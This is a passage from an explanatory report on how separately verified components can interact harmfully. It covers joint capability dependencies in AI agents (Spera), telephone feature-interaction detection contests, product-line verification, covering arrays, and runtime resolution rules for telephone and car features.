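An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. This could not happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because the pair could then reach only what at least one of them could reach alone.

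To Spera's knowledge, this is the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities depend on each other jointly. Spera acknowledges that the logic was already known from Horn clauses (rules of the form "if p and q, then r") and Petri nets (diagrams of processes in which a step can occur once all its inputs are available), and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The new part is the application to agents.

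Checking components individually can guarantee safety if the check is strict enough. Spera concludes that an architecture which checks components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety, but the theorem shows only that checking each agent for f is not enough. In the same example, if no agent is allowed to have u₁, no combination of agents can ever reach f. This check has the same role as evenness in the counter and a similar drawback, since it also excludes agents that would have used u₁ harmlessly.

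The model also leaves out components that prevent harm. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so removing one can never make a safe set unsafe. Removing a filter or an approval step from a real system could make it unsafe.

Spera examined 900 recorded traces of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6 per cent). The rate was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench G3 and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench DAG.

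An automatic rule labelled the ToolBench traces by checking for capabilities that needed several others together and that no chain of single prerequisites could provide. Two people also labelled 50 of these traces by hand, and their agreement was substantial, at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The TaskBench labels came from the benchmark's own dependency graphs.

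Agreement between two people does not show that the automatic rule is accurate, and Spera acknowledges that the rule may count too many or too few dependencies. The same team also processed both sets, and checks on two further benchmarks were still pending. Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as when an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The 42.6 per cent therefore measures how often tools depend on each other jointly, not how often a combination is dangerous.

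The paper's Theorem 8.4 contradicts its three-capability example. According to the theorem, the growth of the closure is submodular, so a capability never adds more to the closure of a larger set than to that of a smaller set contained in it. In the example, the closures of {u₁}, {u₂} and {u₁, u₂} have sizes 1, 1 and 3, so u₂ adds 1 when starting from nothing but 2 when u₁ is already present.

Spera uses this theorem to argue that a greedy method, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. That guarantee fails too. Suppose u₁ and u₂ jointly enable 100 capabilities, and two unrelated capabilities each enable one more. A greedy method with two picks takes the unrelated ones and ends up with 4 capabilities, whereas picking u₁ and u₂ would have given it 102. The main theorem does not depend on this result and still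 holds.

Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a footnote on the first page mentions a provisional patent on the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in getting them adopted.

### When an engineer can keep the old proof

The easiest check is whether the new component can affect anything in the property. In Katz's terms, a variable is independent of the new code if that code never assigns to it and changes nothing that influences its value or decides when it changes. An invariant that involves only independent variables still holds, whatever else the new code does. Compilers already trace these dependencies. The analysis can overestimate influence, so it may flag a harmless addition, but if it finds no influence, the engineer can rely on the result.

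If the property involves variables that the new component uses, the engineer can try to show that the component only observes. To do so, the engineer checks that it assigns nothing to the old variables, always finishes, never blocks the old code or waits for it, and returns control where it took over. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, but it is easy to tell for short code without loops. If the component fails these checks only because it blocks or stops the old code, safety properties still hold.

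For a proof to survive, a new component that changes values the proof depends on must preserve an inductive invariant or satisfy the written assumptions of the old components. Engineers can check this only if someone recorded the invariant or the assumptions. If a model checker reported only "no violation found", they have nothing to check the new code against and must run the model checker again on the whole system. If the addition also changes old steps, as telephone features usually do, those steps need checking too.

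A recorded invariant is especially useful when there are many additions. If each of 1,000 features preserves the same inductive invariant, every combination of them preserves it, so an engineer can make 1,000 checks instead of examining every pair and larger group. These checks rule out only interactions that would violate the invariant, so two features can still conflict in other ways.

These checks suit engineered components, whose steps someone can list. Further training can change every weight in a neural network, which leaves no separate set of new steps to check. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to reuse proofs about networks.

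When the danger comes from joint capabilities, an operator who knows all the rules can compute the closure of a proposed combination before allowing it. Spera's algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the rule set. If a rule is missing, the operator could approve a combination that reaches something forbidden.

Secrecy also depends on how the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that information never flows back to a component it came from. In the example of A and B, if B sent its secret messages somewhere other than A, only B would count them, and an observer could no longer learn anything by comparing the two reports. According to the UC Davis lecture, feedback is also acceptable if each secret message that one component sends to another arrives only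 after the next public input or output.

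## How can harmful interactions be found before release?

Developers of telephone features seldom had a record of the invariants or assumptions to check a new feature against. But they had descriptions of what each feature should do, so researchers looked for ways to find conflicts in those descriptions before a feature went on sale.

### Comparing descriptions

In the simplest method, described in the Bell Labs paper, engineers compare a new feature with each old one by hand. They need only ordinary documents, but they find only what those documents mention. In filtering, a program does the first pass by comparing short summaries of the features and discarding pairs that are unlikely to conflict. People or slower tools then examine the remaining pairs. Calder and colleagues found that researchers in this area preferred filtering because many accepted that automatic tools could only guide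 a thorough manual analysis.

*Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes, 2005) summarises each feature in four parts. For call forwarding on busy, A is the caller, B is the subscriber and C is the person B forwards calls to.

| Part | Call forwarding on busy |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | B has the feature, has chosen C, and is busy |
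| Trigger | A calls B |
| Results | The network redirects A, and A calls C |
| Constraints | A, B and C are three different people |

The designer also lists statements that contradict each other, such as "B is busy" and "B is idle". The program then looks for features that respond to the same trigger with different results. For example, if B also has unconditional forwarding to D, a call from A to B should go to both C and D.

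The program also checks whether one feature's results trigger another feature. In the screened call, B's forwarding produces "A calls C", which triggers A's screening, and screening would refuse that call. The program can flag this pair without simulating a call.

Gorse and colleagues tried this on nine features of an internet telephone system that the company Mitel was designing. The filter flagged 43 possible interactions, 21 from shared triggers and 22 from one feature triggering another. They had a detailed model of six of the features and ran tests on it. They report that none of the possible interactions among those six was real, because Mitel's designers knew the features well and had already avoided the conflicts.

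The filter was right to flag at least one of those pairs. In the model, unconditional forwarding takes priority over forwarding on busy even when B is busy, which is the resolution Mitel had chosen. Gorse and colleagues say the designer may accept this and discourage customers from having both features. But forwarding on busy then never does what it is meant to do, so the two features do interact under the definition used by Calder and colleagues.

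A filter can also miss interactions that the summaries and the list of contradictions don't cover. Mitel's filter compared only pairs, so it could not find conflicts that need three features. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a more cautious test that flags every interaction but also some harmless combinations. People then have to analyse every flagged spot by hand.

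### Running two features together

Researchers can look for harmful interactions by running a model of the combined system. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes how a team in Grenoble did this for twelve telephone features. Their model had four users, each with the basic service and up to two features. The team also described what users can physically do. For instance, nobody can hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. They had 5 to 10 properties to check for each combination of features.

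One of the features, calling number delivery, shows a subscriber who is calling. Its main property, for a subscriber x and a caller z, is

Display(x, z) ⇔ StartRinging(x, z)

x's telephone shows z's number when it starts ringing for z's call, and at no other time. Suppose A and B both have this feature, and A forwards all calls to B.

1. Z dials A's number.
2. Number delivery responds to the dialling by showing Z's number on A's telephone.
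3. Forwarding diverts the call, and B's telephone rings.
4. B's telephone doesn't show Z's number, because Z didn't dial B.

The property fails for A, whose telephone shows a number without ringing, and for B, whose telephone rings without showing one.

The way the team combined the features affected which failures they could detect. When they gave forwarding priority, it suppressed the message to A's display, so the failure for A disappeared. When neither feature had priority, both failures remained. If the real switch gives forwarding priority, the failure for A will not occur in practice, but otherwise a model with that priority will hide a real problem.

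The team searched the model with a testing tool, Lutess, and a model checker, Lesar. Lutess generated random but physically possible user actions and checked for violations, running about a million test cases for each combination.

Lesar was tested on 12 pairs of features (some of which combined a feature with itself), and it ran out of time or memory on four. Lutess had found 12 interactions in the same pairs. Lesar found six of them, and the six it missed were all in the four pairs it could not finish. For the simplest pairs, however, Lesar proved every property, whichever users had the features. Lutess could not prove that a property always held, and its testers had to decide in advance who had which feature.

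Checking with Lesar was difficult because the number of states grows very quickly as telephones and features are added, a problem called state explosion. If one telephone has 10 possible states, four telephones have 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations of states. If a new feature triples the number of states of each telephone, the total rises to 30⁴ = 810,000. Even the simplest pairs in du Bousquet's study had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions between them. Reducing the number of users from four to three did not help with the four difficult pairs.

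Muffy Calder and Alice Miller faced the same problem in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*. They checked pairs of features against properties written in LTL, a logic for describing how a system behaves over time, and the number of states and cases to check grew quickly. They reduced the work by shrinking the models and using symmetry. For instance, if users differ only in name, a result about A calling B also applies to C calling D. These reductions let them analyze feature interactions more extensively than others in the field.

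Calder and colleagues report that few groups managed an exhaustive search and that most examined only selected behaviour. They mention one notable industrial case, in which Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith used a model checker on parts of Lucent's PathStar access server.

Even a completed search can give a wrong result. The Grenoble team once proved a false property because their description of the users excluded things that real users could do. The error was in the description of the environment, as it was with the stopping distance in Jackson's lift. Du Bousquet therefore recommends simulating that description before trusting a proof that depends on it.

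### The detection contests

The Grenoble team did this work for a contest held with the 1998 workshop on feature interactions. The six contestants had five months to analyse ten features and then about two weeks to analyse two more, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) adds that contestants had to use automated tools and find every pairwise interaction in the features' requirements. The organisers compared the entries with a list of interactions they believed existed.

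Lutess won. It reported 83 interactions, of which the organisers rejected 14, and missed 19 on their list. If the other 69 were all on the list, Lutess found 69 out of 88, or 78 per cent. Du Bousquet also says that three quarters of the 83 were valid, which doesn't quite match the 14 rejections but gives a similar detection rate of 77 per cent. By either estimate, even the winning tool missed more than a fifth of the interactions that the organisers expected.

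Most of the disagreement was over the properties rather than the search. For example, the Teen Line feature blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should not pay for calls made during those hours without the code. Lutess then found that a forwarded call could still add a charge. The organisers rejected this interaction because they did not consider the team's property a requirement, though a parent paying for Teen Line might have agreed with the team.

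The missed interactions had a similar cause. With most features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting it may not. The descriptions did not specify when a call ends, so the team wrote no property about it for Lutess to check.

Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000), in *Second Feature Interaction Contest*, set out the rules for another contest, held with the 2000 workshop, and encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. Tools were judged by how many features they could describe and how many valid interactions they found. Entrants again had about five months for the main set of features, then two weeks to analyse two additions, call transfer and group ringing. The organisers' *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* records "several submissions".

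According to Calder and colleagues, the two contests revealed unexpected interactions, whereas most other experiments in the field used cases researchers already knew. The scoring in 1998 did not encourage such discoveries, because entrants risked having an interaction rejected if the organisers had not considered it.

Some later tools rely less on properties written for each feature. In a dissertation on cars' active safety features, Juarez defines conflicts by what the features do to the car's controls. For example, one feature might open the throttle while another turns the wheel sharply, which could make the car roll over. A model checker then searches the designs for such combinations. Experts still have to say which combinations are dangerous, but don't have to anticipate which features will cause them.

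*Exploring feature interactions without specifications* (2018) presents VarXplorer, a tool that needs no stated properties. It runs a program and draws a graph of how the program's features affect each other, for instance when one suppresses another. In an experiment with 24 people, those using the graphs identified suspicious interactions more than three times as fast as those using the best existing tool. A person still has to decide whether a suspicious interaction is harmful.

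### Checking a whole product line

The contests mostly concerned pairs of features, but software companies often sell programs with many optional features. A product line is a family of programs built from a shared base and a set of such features, and a configuration is one selection of those features. A product line with 33 independent on-off features has 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, configurations. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has thousands of options (Apel 2013).

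Developers can check every configuration separately, check a sample, or check all of them in a single run. In *Feature-Aware Verification*, Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011) compared separate checks with a single run. They built a tool, SPLverifier, and applied it to an email client they had written from Hall's specification, which drew on AT&T's knowledge of email.

The client has ten features:

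- the basic client, a mail queue, an address book and key management
- encryption, decryption, signing and checking of signatures
- automatic replies and automatic forwarding

Ten on-off features would give 1,024 configurations, but some features require others, which leaves 40 valid ones.

Each property concerns a single feature and does not mention features developed independently of it. The encryption property, for example, is that a message that arrives encrypted never leaves in plain text. To check this, SPLverifier adds code that records whether each incoming message is encrypted and reports an error if an encrypted one goes out in plain text. This check can detect a conflict with forwarding, even though the property does not mention that feature.

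1. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message.
2. Bob's client decrypts it.
3. Forwarding sends it on to Carol.
4. Bob's client doesn't have Carol's public key, which it needs to encrypt messages to her, so the message leaves in plain text.

SPLverifier found ten interactions in the client, eight of which involved encryption or forwarding. Hall had already documented nine. In the tenth, the client forwards a message to someone who cannot decrypt it. Apel and colleagues based their properties on Hall's work, so finding the nine known interactions mainly confirms that the tool works as intended. The new one is better evidence that checking properties of individual features can reveal undocumented conflicts.

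### One run for every configuration

To check all 40 configurations in a single run, SPLverifier combines them into one program. It gives each feature a variable that says whether the feature is present. Wherever a feature would change the program, the tool keeps both versions of the code and uses the variable to choose between them. For example:

if Forward is on, forward the message; then store it in the mailbox

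SPLverifier also adds a condition that rules out invalid configurations. It leaves the variables unset, so the model checker must consider every valid combination. Apel and colleagues proved that this gives the same verdict on each configuration as checking that configuration separately, provided the code of every configuration passes basic consistency checks.

The better method depended on whether there was an interaction to find.

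| Task | Faster method | Difference in run time |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that an interaction never occurs | One run for all configurations | About 10 times |
| Find an interaction that does occur | Separate checks | 10 to 100 times |

Separate checks can prove that an interaction never occurs only if they cover every configuration that has the relevant feature, and they repeat much of the same work. A single run on the combined program examines the shared code only once. When the goal is to find an interaction, however, separate checks can stop at the first faulty configuration, and each configuration is smaller than the combined program.

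The number of separate checks needed also depends on how many configurations are faulty. Encryption and decryption interact in all 40, so the first check always finds the problem. Encryption and signature checking interact in only 8. If we check the configurations in random order, we need 41/9, or about 4.6, checks on average to find a faulty one, and at worst 33. The single run found this interaction in five seconds.

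Apel and colleagues suggest checking some configurations separately early in development, when there are many faults to find, and relying more on the single run as interactions become rarer. The experiment had only 40 configurations, few enough to check separately, so it does not show how well the single run would work on a product line with millions.

Featured transition systems, developed by Andreas Classen and colleagues, are another way to check all configurations together. In these models, each transition is allowed only when the features it needs are present. In an example from *Measuring Behaviour Interactions between Product-Line Features* (Atlee, Fahrenberg and Legay, 2015), a cash machine can take the transition "cancel" only if it has feature C.

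Take the counter that starts at 0, and suppose that both of its actions are optional. Add, which adds 2, needs feature A. Nudge, which changes 0 to 1, needs feature N. The forbidden value, 3, is reachable by this route:

0 → 1 (needs N) → 3 (needs A)

A model checker that tracks these conditions finds that the property fails when A and N are both present and holds in the other three configurations. Developers can then see which combinations to forbid. According to Apel and colleagues, Classen's group tested the method on a mine pump controller with nine features, where it was much faster than checking each configuration separately.

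### Testing a million configurations with eight tests

If a product line is too large for a model checker, developers can test a sample of its configurations. With 20 on-off features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, but eight tests are enough to cover every pair of settings. For any two features A and B, the tests include at least one with both on, one with both off, one with only A on, and one with only B on.

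To build the eight tests, we turn every feature off in test 1. We then turn each feature on in four of the other seven tests, never using the same four for two features. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 features.

To see why this works, take any two of the features.

- Both are off in test 1.
- Each is on in four of the remaining seven tests. Since 4 + 4 is more than 7, they must both be on in at least one.
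- They have different sets of four tests, so each is on in at least one test where the other is off.

Testers call such a set of tests a covering array. Eight tests can cover up to 35 features, while seven can cover at most 15. Some features are incompatible with each other or depend on each other, so a tool has to build the array from valid configurations and may need more tests.

The array lists only which features to turn on, so testers still have to choose what to do with each configuration. A tester might turn on both encryption and forwarding in the email client but never send an encrypted message that the client has to forward. The test would then pass, even though the configuration contains the interaction.

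### When two features are not enough

A pairwise array can miss an interaction that appears only when three features are on. *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, by Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, gives an example with an underground train. One feature raises a fire alarm when it detects smoke. Another applies the emergency brake if there is an alarm while the train is moving. A third disables the emergency brake in tunnels, because a train should not stop there during a fire.

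Four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for these three features.

| Test | Smoke alarm | Brake on alarm | Tunnel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

Suppose that in every test, smoke appears while the train is moving through a tunnel. If all three features were on, one would apply the brake and another would disable it. Test 4 includes both of those features, but the smoke alarm is off, so nothing triggers the brake, and none of the four tests reveals the conflict.

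Fantechi and colleagues prove that, in their framework, any interaction among three features is due to an interaction between two of them, and they conclude that checking pairs is enough. Each feature in the framework is a rule that makes certain statements true or false when a condition is met. Two features interact if one can stop the other from acting, or if running them in a different order gives contradictory results. In the train example, the brake conflicts with the tunnel rule.

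That conclusion applies to analysing the rules, but it does not make the four tests sufficient. An analyst can consider any situation in which both rules apply, including one where the alarm has already gone off, but a test covers only the situations that arise in the configuration under test. In test 4, the alarm never goes off. A tester who knew about the problem could trigger the alarm by hand, but one who was only following the pairwise array would have no reason to do so.

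Fantechi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on what counts as a three-way interaction, and that some have reported examples. The proof may not apply under a different definition.

### How many conditions real faults need

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied how many conditions had to occur together to trigger faults in real software. The table shows the percentage of faults that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

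| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Tests that covered every pair of conditions would have triggered at least 70 per cent of the faults in each of these systems, and 97 per cent of those in the medical devices. But nearly a third of the web server's faults needed three or more conditions, so these tests would have caught them only by chance. No fault needed more than six conditions.

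These figures may make faults look simpler than they are. The study counted only reported faults, and a fault that needs an unusual combination of conditions is more likely to go unnoticed. The conditions also included input values, so the results do not directly show how many optional features a fault needs.

In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2014), Iago Abal, Claus Brabrand and Andrzej Wąsowski examined bugs that appeared only in some configurations of optional features. Most of the bugs needed a combination of at least two options, and some needed three or more. The researchers found them by searching through past fixes, so this sample also excludes any bugs that nobody had discovered.

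Covering larger combinations of features takes more tests. Six on-off features have 64 possible settings, and each test covers one, so covering them all takes at least 64 tests. The eight tests for 20 features can cover at most an eighth of the settings of any six features, and at most half for any four. This coverage may be acceptable for finding ordinary bugs, but it cannot establish a safety property.

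### The need for a list and a switch

All these methods work only if someone can list the features. The filter needs a summary of each feature, SPLverifier gives each a variable, and a covering array has a setting for each. Even VarXplorer, which needs no stated properties, needs a list of the features to compare. If developers leave a feature off the list, they may test many configurations without ever changing its setting.

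To test configurations, developers must also be able to turn features on and off. Some additions to a neural network allow this, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. A team with 20 adapters that could work in any combination could try every pair with the same eight tests.

A circuit that forms inside the network during further training usually has neither a place on such a list nor a switch.

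## How can a system cope with interactions nobody foresaw?

Checks before release miss some interactions, and nobody can check a feature they have never seen. Reiff-Marganiec points out that once the telephone market opened to competition, an operator might first encounter a rival's feature when it was already running on the network. Researchers therefore looked for rules or mechanisms, called resolutions, that could decide what happens when running features conflict. These methods suit engineered features, because the system has to intercept each feature's request before it takes effect.

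### Trying each alternative and undoing it

Dave Marples and Evan Magill designed a feature manager, a program that sits between the telephones and the features and receives every message. Each feature runs inside a wrapper that can copy it, so nobody has to change the feature's code or tell the manager what the feature does.

Suppose B has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and A calls while B is talking to someone else.

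1. The manager tells every wrapper to copy its feature, then passes A's call to all of them.
2. The basic telephone service responds that B is busy. The manager passes this response to the copies, in case it triggers anything.
3. Call waiting responds by sending B a tone, and forwarding responds by redirecting A to C. Two features have responded to one event, so the manager assumes that they interact.
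4. The manager follows call waiting's response first. It passes the response to the copies, collects whatever they do next, and continues until no feature responds. No telephone has received anything yet.
5. It rolls the features back to their state before step 4 and follows forwarding's response in the same way.
6. The manager now has two complete versions of what could happen. Once someone has chosen one, it commits that version by sending the messages to the real telephones and leaving the features in the matching states.

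The method also detects cases in which one feature's response triggers another. In the screened call, for example, B's forwarding connects A to C, whom A has blocked. If the forwarding message still names A as the caller, A's screening can reject the call before C's telephone rings. But the manager cannot detect an interaction in which one feature fails to respond because another has hidden an event from it.

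In the original design, a human operator chose between the alternatives, and the manager reused that choice if the same conflict came up again. A caller cannot wait long for an operator, so Reiff-Marganiec developed rules for choosing automatically. These rules remove duplicate alternatives, prefer those that satisfy the most features, and then apply priorities.

The number of versions of a call that the manager has to explore can grow quickly. If three features respond at each of four successive steps, there are 3⁴ = 81. The manager also needs a single point through which all messages pass, which an office exchange has but the public telephone network lacks. Old switch software may not allow a feature to be copied, although the manager can sometimes reset the feature and replay its earlier messages to get the same effect.

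### Letting features negotiate

Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen proposed resolving conflicts between features by negotiation. Each feature has a software agent that is given the feature's goals and exchanges proposals with the other agents. Suppose A, who hides their number, calls B, who accepts calls only from people who identify themselves. B's agent asks for the number, A's agent refuses but offers A's name, and B's agent accepts. A rule that gave one feature priority would have revealed the number or blocked the call.

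The agents can bargain directly or through a negotiator that remembers past solutions, or they can leave the decision to an arbitrator. In a variant by Buhr and colleagues, features write their intentions in a shared data space called a blackboard, where other features can change them. Amer and colleagues added scores from 0 to 100 for how desirable each outcome is, and the system chooses the outcome with the highest score.

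Calder and colleagues note that negotiation still depends on advance knowledge, because the agents must know when two goals conflict. The other methods that work during a call also depend on advance knowledge, to varying degrees.

| Method | What somebody must supply in advance |
|---|---|
| Lookup tables | How to treat each pair of features |
| Recorded behaviour | A recording of what each feature does, made before it goes live |
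| Rollback | Nothing about the features, but a way to copy or reset them |
| Negotiation | Features that can negotiate, and knowledge of which goals conflict |

A lookup table grows much faster than a set of recordings as features are added. Rollback needs the least information about features, but this also makes it harder to choose a good resolution. Calder and colleagues found that the methods given the most information in advance produced the best resolutions. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues likewise considered the information available during a call too limited for resolving conflicts, so in *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution* they combined it with analysis done beforehand.

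### Features in a chain

Michael Jackson, who devised the lift example, and Pamela Zave took a different approach in Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), which they conceived in 1996. In DFC, each feature is a box, and a call passes through a chain of boxes, first the caller's and then those of the person called. A box can pass a signal on, change it, absorb it or place a new call. A box with nothing to do passes everything on, so the rest of the chain works as if that box were absent.

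Suppose B's part of the chain looks like this:

A → forwarding on busy → call waiting → B's telephone

If B is already talking when A calls, B's telephone sends back a busy signal, which reaches call waiting first. Call waiting absorbs the signal and sends B a tone, so the signal never reaches forwarding. But if B already has a second call waiting, call waiting passes the signal on, and forwarding sends A to another number. The two features work together, although neither contains any code about the other.

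The order of the boxes determines which feature acts first, but designers have to choose that order and cannot set the priority separately for each kind of signal. A new call reaches forwarding before call waiting, but a busy signal reaches them in the opposite order.

Reordering the features cannot fix the screened call, because A's screening is in A's part of the chain and always checks the call before B's forwarding changes the destination to C. Zave treats such address changes as a separate problem, with its own principles and conventions for all features to follow.

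Zave also describes interactions that arise when features use the sound channel for commands, as when two features both listen for the # key. Her proposed method eliminates some of these interactions, and she left the rest for future work. She calls interactions among features used during a call, with several people or devices, the "most difficult and most mysterious" kind.

### One rule for each variable

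Cars need a different kind of resolution because their features often ask for different amounts of the same thing. Suppose cruise control asks for 110 km/h, a feature that reads speed limits from a map asks for 80, and emergency braking asks for 0. If the rule for speed is that the lowest request wins, then

min(110, 80, 0) = 0

and the car stops. If another feature later asks for 60, the rule stays the same, and nobody has to compare the new feature with the other three.

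Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, proposed giving each variable its own rule for resolving conflicting requests. They studied 24 car features and found only six variables that more than one feature changed, so six rules were enough. The steering rule averages the requests, and the warning chime rule picks the most urgent sound. The brake pressure rule normally takes the highest request, but it switches to the average if the car is swaying, because several features may then be working to steady it. If three features request 20, 30 and 70 units of pressure, the rule applies 70 in normal driving and 40 when the car sways.

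Some rules also rank requests by type. Bocovich and Atlee's rule for acceleration puts the driver's requests first, then those of safety features, then all others, and selects the lowest request from the highest-ranked group that has any. For brake pressure, safety features rank above the driver.

Bocovich and Atlee proved that the outputs of their rules never conflict, and that each rule gives exactly one result if its designer meets certain conditions. A conflict here means that features set one variable to different values, or that one feature changes an object while another removes it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out some dangerous combinations. For example, if a driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature brakes, the acceleration rule selects the driver's input and the brake rule selects the safety feature's. Each variable has a single value, but the engine and the brakes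 work against each other. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that brake pressure affects acceleration and leave such dependencies to future work.

Their study tested whether the rules could be written in a suitable language, rather than whether a car would drive well with them.

### Testing the rules in a simulator

Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, ran 15 features in a driving simulator. They found that a rule for resolving feature interactions could give a sensible result each time and still make the car drive badly. Suppose cruise control is set to 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 90. The speed-limit feature requests a lower speed only when the car exceeds 90. Once the car has slowed down, the requests stop and cruise control speeds it up again, so the speed keeps fluctuating around the limit.

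Zibaeenejad and colleagues solved this by letting a feature request a bound as well as a target. The speed-limit feature now sends a standing request to keep the speed at or below 90, and the car's speed settles there smoothly.

They also dealt with one dependency between variables by passing the planned steering angle to the speed rule, which slows the car enough to keep its sideways acceleration below 1.176 m/s². In a bend with a radius of r metres, the highest permitted speed v, in metres per second, is given by

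v² / r = 1.176

For a radius of 100 metres, v is about 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h.

In the hardest test, the car started at 75 km/h with the same cruise setting and speed limit, and accelerated smoothly to 90 km/h. After 11 seconds another car cut in at 80 km/h, and the simulated car braked sharply until it had a safe gap, then matched the other car's speed. The driver then asked for an automatic lane change, which the system blocked because a vehicle was in the blind spot. It allowed the change once that vehicle had gone.

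These results show that the rules can handle a sequence of conflicts without jerking the car. But the researchers wrote the features themselves from public descriptions and tested only one pair of dependent variables. They left out anti-lock brakes and three other features that act directly on parts such as the brakes, because they thought a general rule was unlikely to coordinate these well.

### When the lowest speed is dangerous

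Zibaeenejad and colleagues chose the lowest acceleration because they considered it more likely to be safe. That is usually reasonable, but suppose a car is on a level crossing when the barrier comes down in front of it. Emergency braking detects the barrier and commands 0. Another feature detects an approaching train and commands 40 km/h, to break through the barrier and get off the track. The rule selects 0, so the car stays on the track.

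Giving emergencies priority does not help, because both requests are emergencies and the rule takes the lowest of them.

Averaging has a similar weakness. Zibaeenejad and colleagues used a steering rule that averages all emergency requests. If one feature requests 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and another requests 10 degrees right, the average is 0 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either request alone would have avoided the crash. None of the features in their study made emergency steering requests, so their tests could not reveal this problem.

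In both cases, a new feature made the designer's assumption about the variable false. For speed, the designer assumed that slower is safer, and for steering, that a value between two safe values is also safe. A developer adding a feature therefore needs to check these assumptions but does not need to compare the feature with every existing one.

### Keeping features apart

A system can also prevent conflicts by isolating features from each other. Calder and colleagues describe a simple form of isolation, in which the international standard for intelligent networks stops certain services from being active together in the same segment of a call. If a system applied this rule to call waiting and call forwarding, the two features could not compete for a call, but they also could not cooperate as they do in the DFC chain, where forwarding takes over when call waiting has no room for another caller.

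The rule probably would not prevent the screened call, because A's screening and B's forwarding act on different segments. Features can also interact without sharing any software. In a house, one feature may turn up the heating when a room is cold, while another opens the windows when the air is stale. Even if they run on separate computers, each affects the room that the other measures.

A system can isolate a feature temporarily. In the system that Zibaeenejad and colleagues tested, an automatic lane change runs without interference from most other features. This prevents the lane-keeping feature from steering the car back halfway through, but the system also ignores the blind-spot warning during the manoeuvre. If a vehicle enters the blind spot after the lane change has begun, only the driver or an emergency feature can stop the lane change.

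### Who has used these methods?

In 2003, Calder and colleagues could name only two apparent industrial implementations of methods that resolve conflicts during a call, and both used negotiation. One was MediaPath, a Mitel product that used a blackboard. The other was the Touring Machine, though the same review elsewhere calls it an experimental platform. There was no conclusive report of how well negotiation worked on it. Feature managers were mostly academic prototypes.

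The best evidence of DFC's later use comes from internet telephony. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's own history, a team at AT&T used DFC to build eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage. CallVantage became AT&T's first public internet telephone service and had 100,000 customers. The team later used DFC for AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, and DFC became part of a Java standard for programs that handle internet calls.

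This shows that developers could build and run a large commercial service quickly in this way. We can't tell from this how many interactions DFC prevented, since the history includes no count and no comparison with a service built by other means. DFC also depends on designers choosing the order of the boxes, so its success is little evidence for or against methods such as rollback, which try to manage without knowledge of that order.

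The evidence for resolution by variable is weaker, because Bocovich and Atlee analysed written descriptions and Zibaeenejad and colleagues used a simulator. Cars do need a way to handle such interactions, though. Both papers cite the 2010 Toyota Prius, whose braking features interacted in a way that reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to several crashes and injuries.

### Can a resolution preserve the original property?

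The main objection to all these methods is that they can resolve a conflict and still violate a property that was verified earlier. Suppose a feature manager resolves the screened call in favour of forwarding. The system now behaves consistently, but it connects A to C, which the earlier verification had ruled out.

One option is to end the call, and many of the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed did this. If the system ends the call before C answers, the safety property holds, but B's forwarding fails. A car has no equally low-risk option, since stopping can itself be dangerous.

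Bocovich and Atlee argue that their rules often let every feature contribute to the result, instead of letting one override another. This helps with preferences, such as how warm a car should be, but not with strict limits. If one feature limits the speed to 80 km/h and another sets a target of 110, the average is 95, which breaks the limit.

A better approach is to give the property itself to a resolver such as Marples and Magill's manager, which already explores each alternative before anything reaches the telephones. Given the rule "A is never connected to C", the manager could reject any alternative that would connect them. This would work even for interactions nobody foresaw, because nobody would have to identify in advance which features might cause the problem. But somebody would have to write the property down, and the manager would need a way to determine who is connected to whom.

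Checking one event at a time may also catch a problem too late. The counter that must never reach 3 has one action that adds 2 and another, Nudge, that changes 0 to 1. A manager that checks only for 3 would allow Nudge, because 1 is permitted. It would then have to refuse the next request to add 2, leaving the counter at 1 forever. If the manager had checked that the number stays even, which is the inductive invariant behind the original proof, it would have refused Nudge and the counter could have kept running.

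## How do new components form while a neural network is trained?

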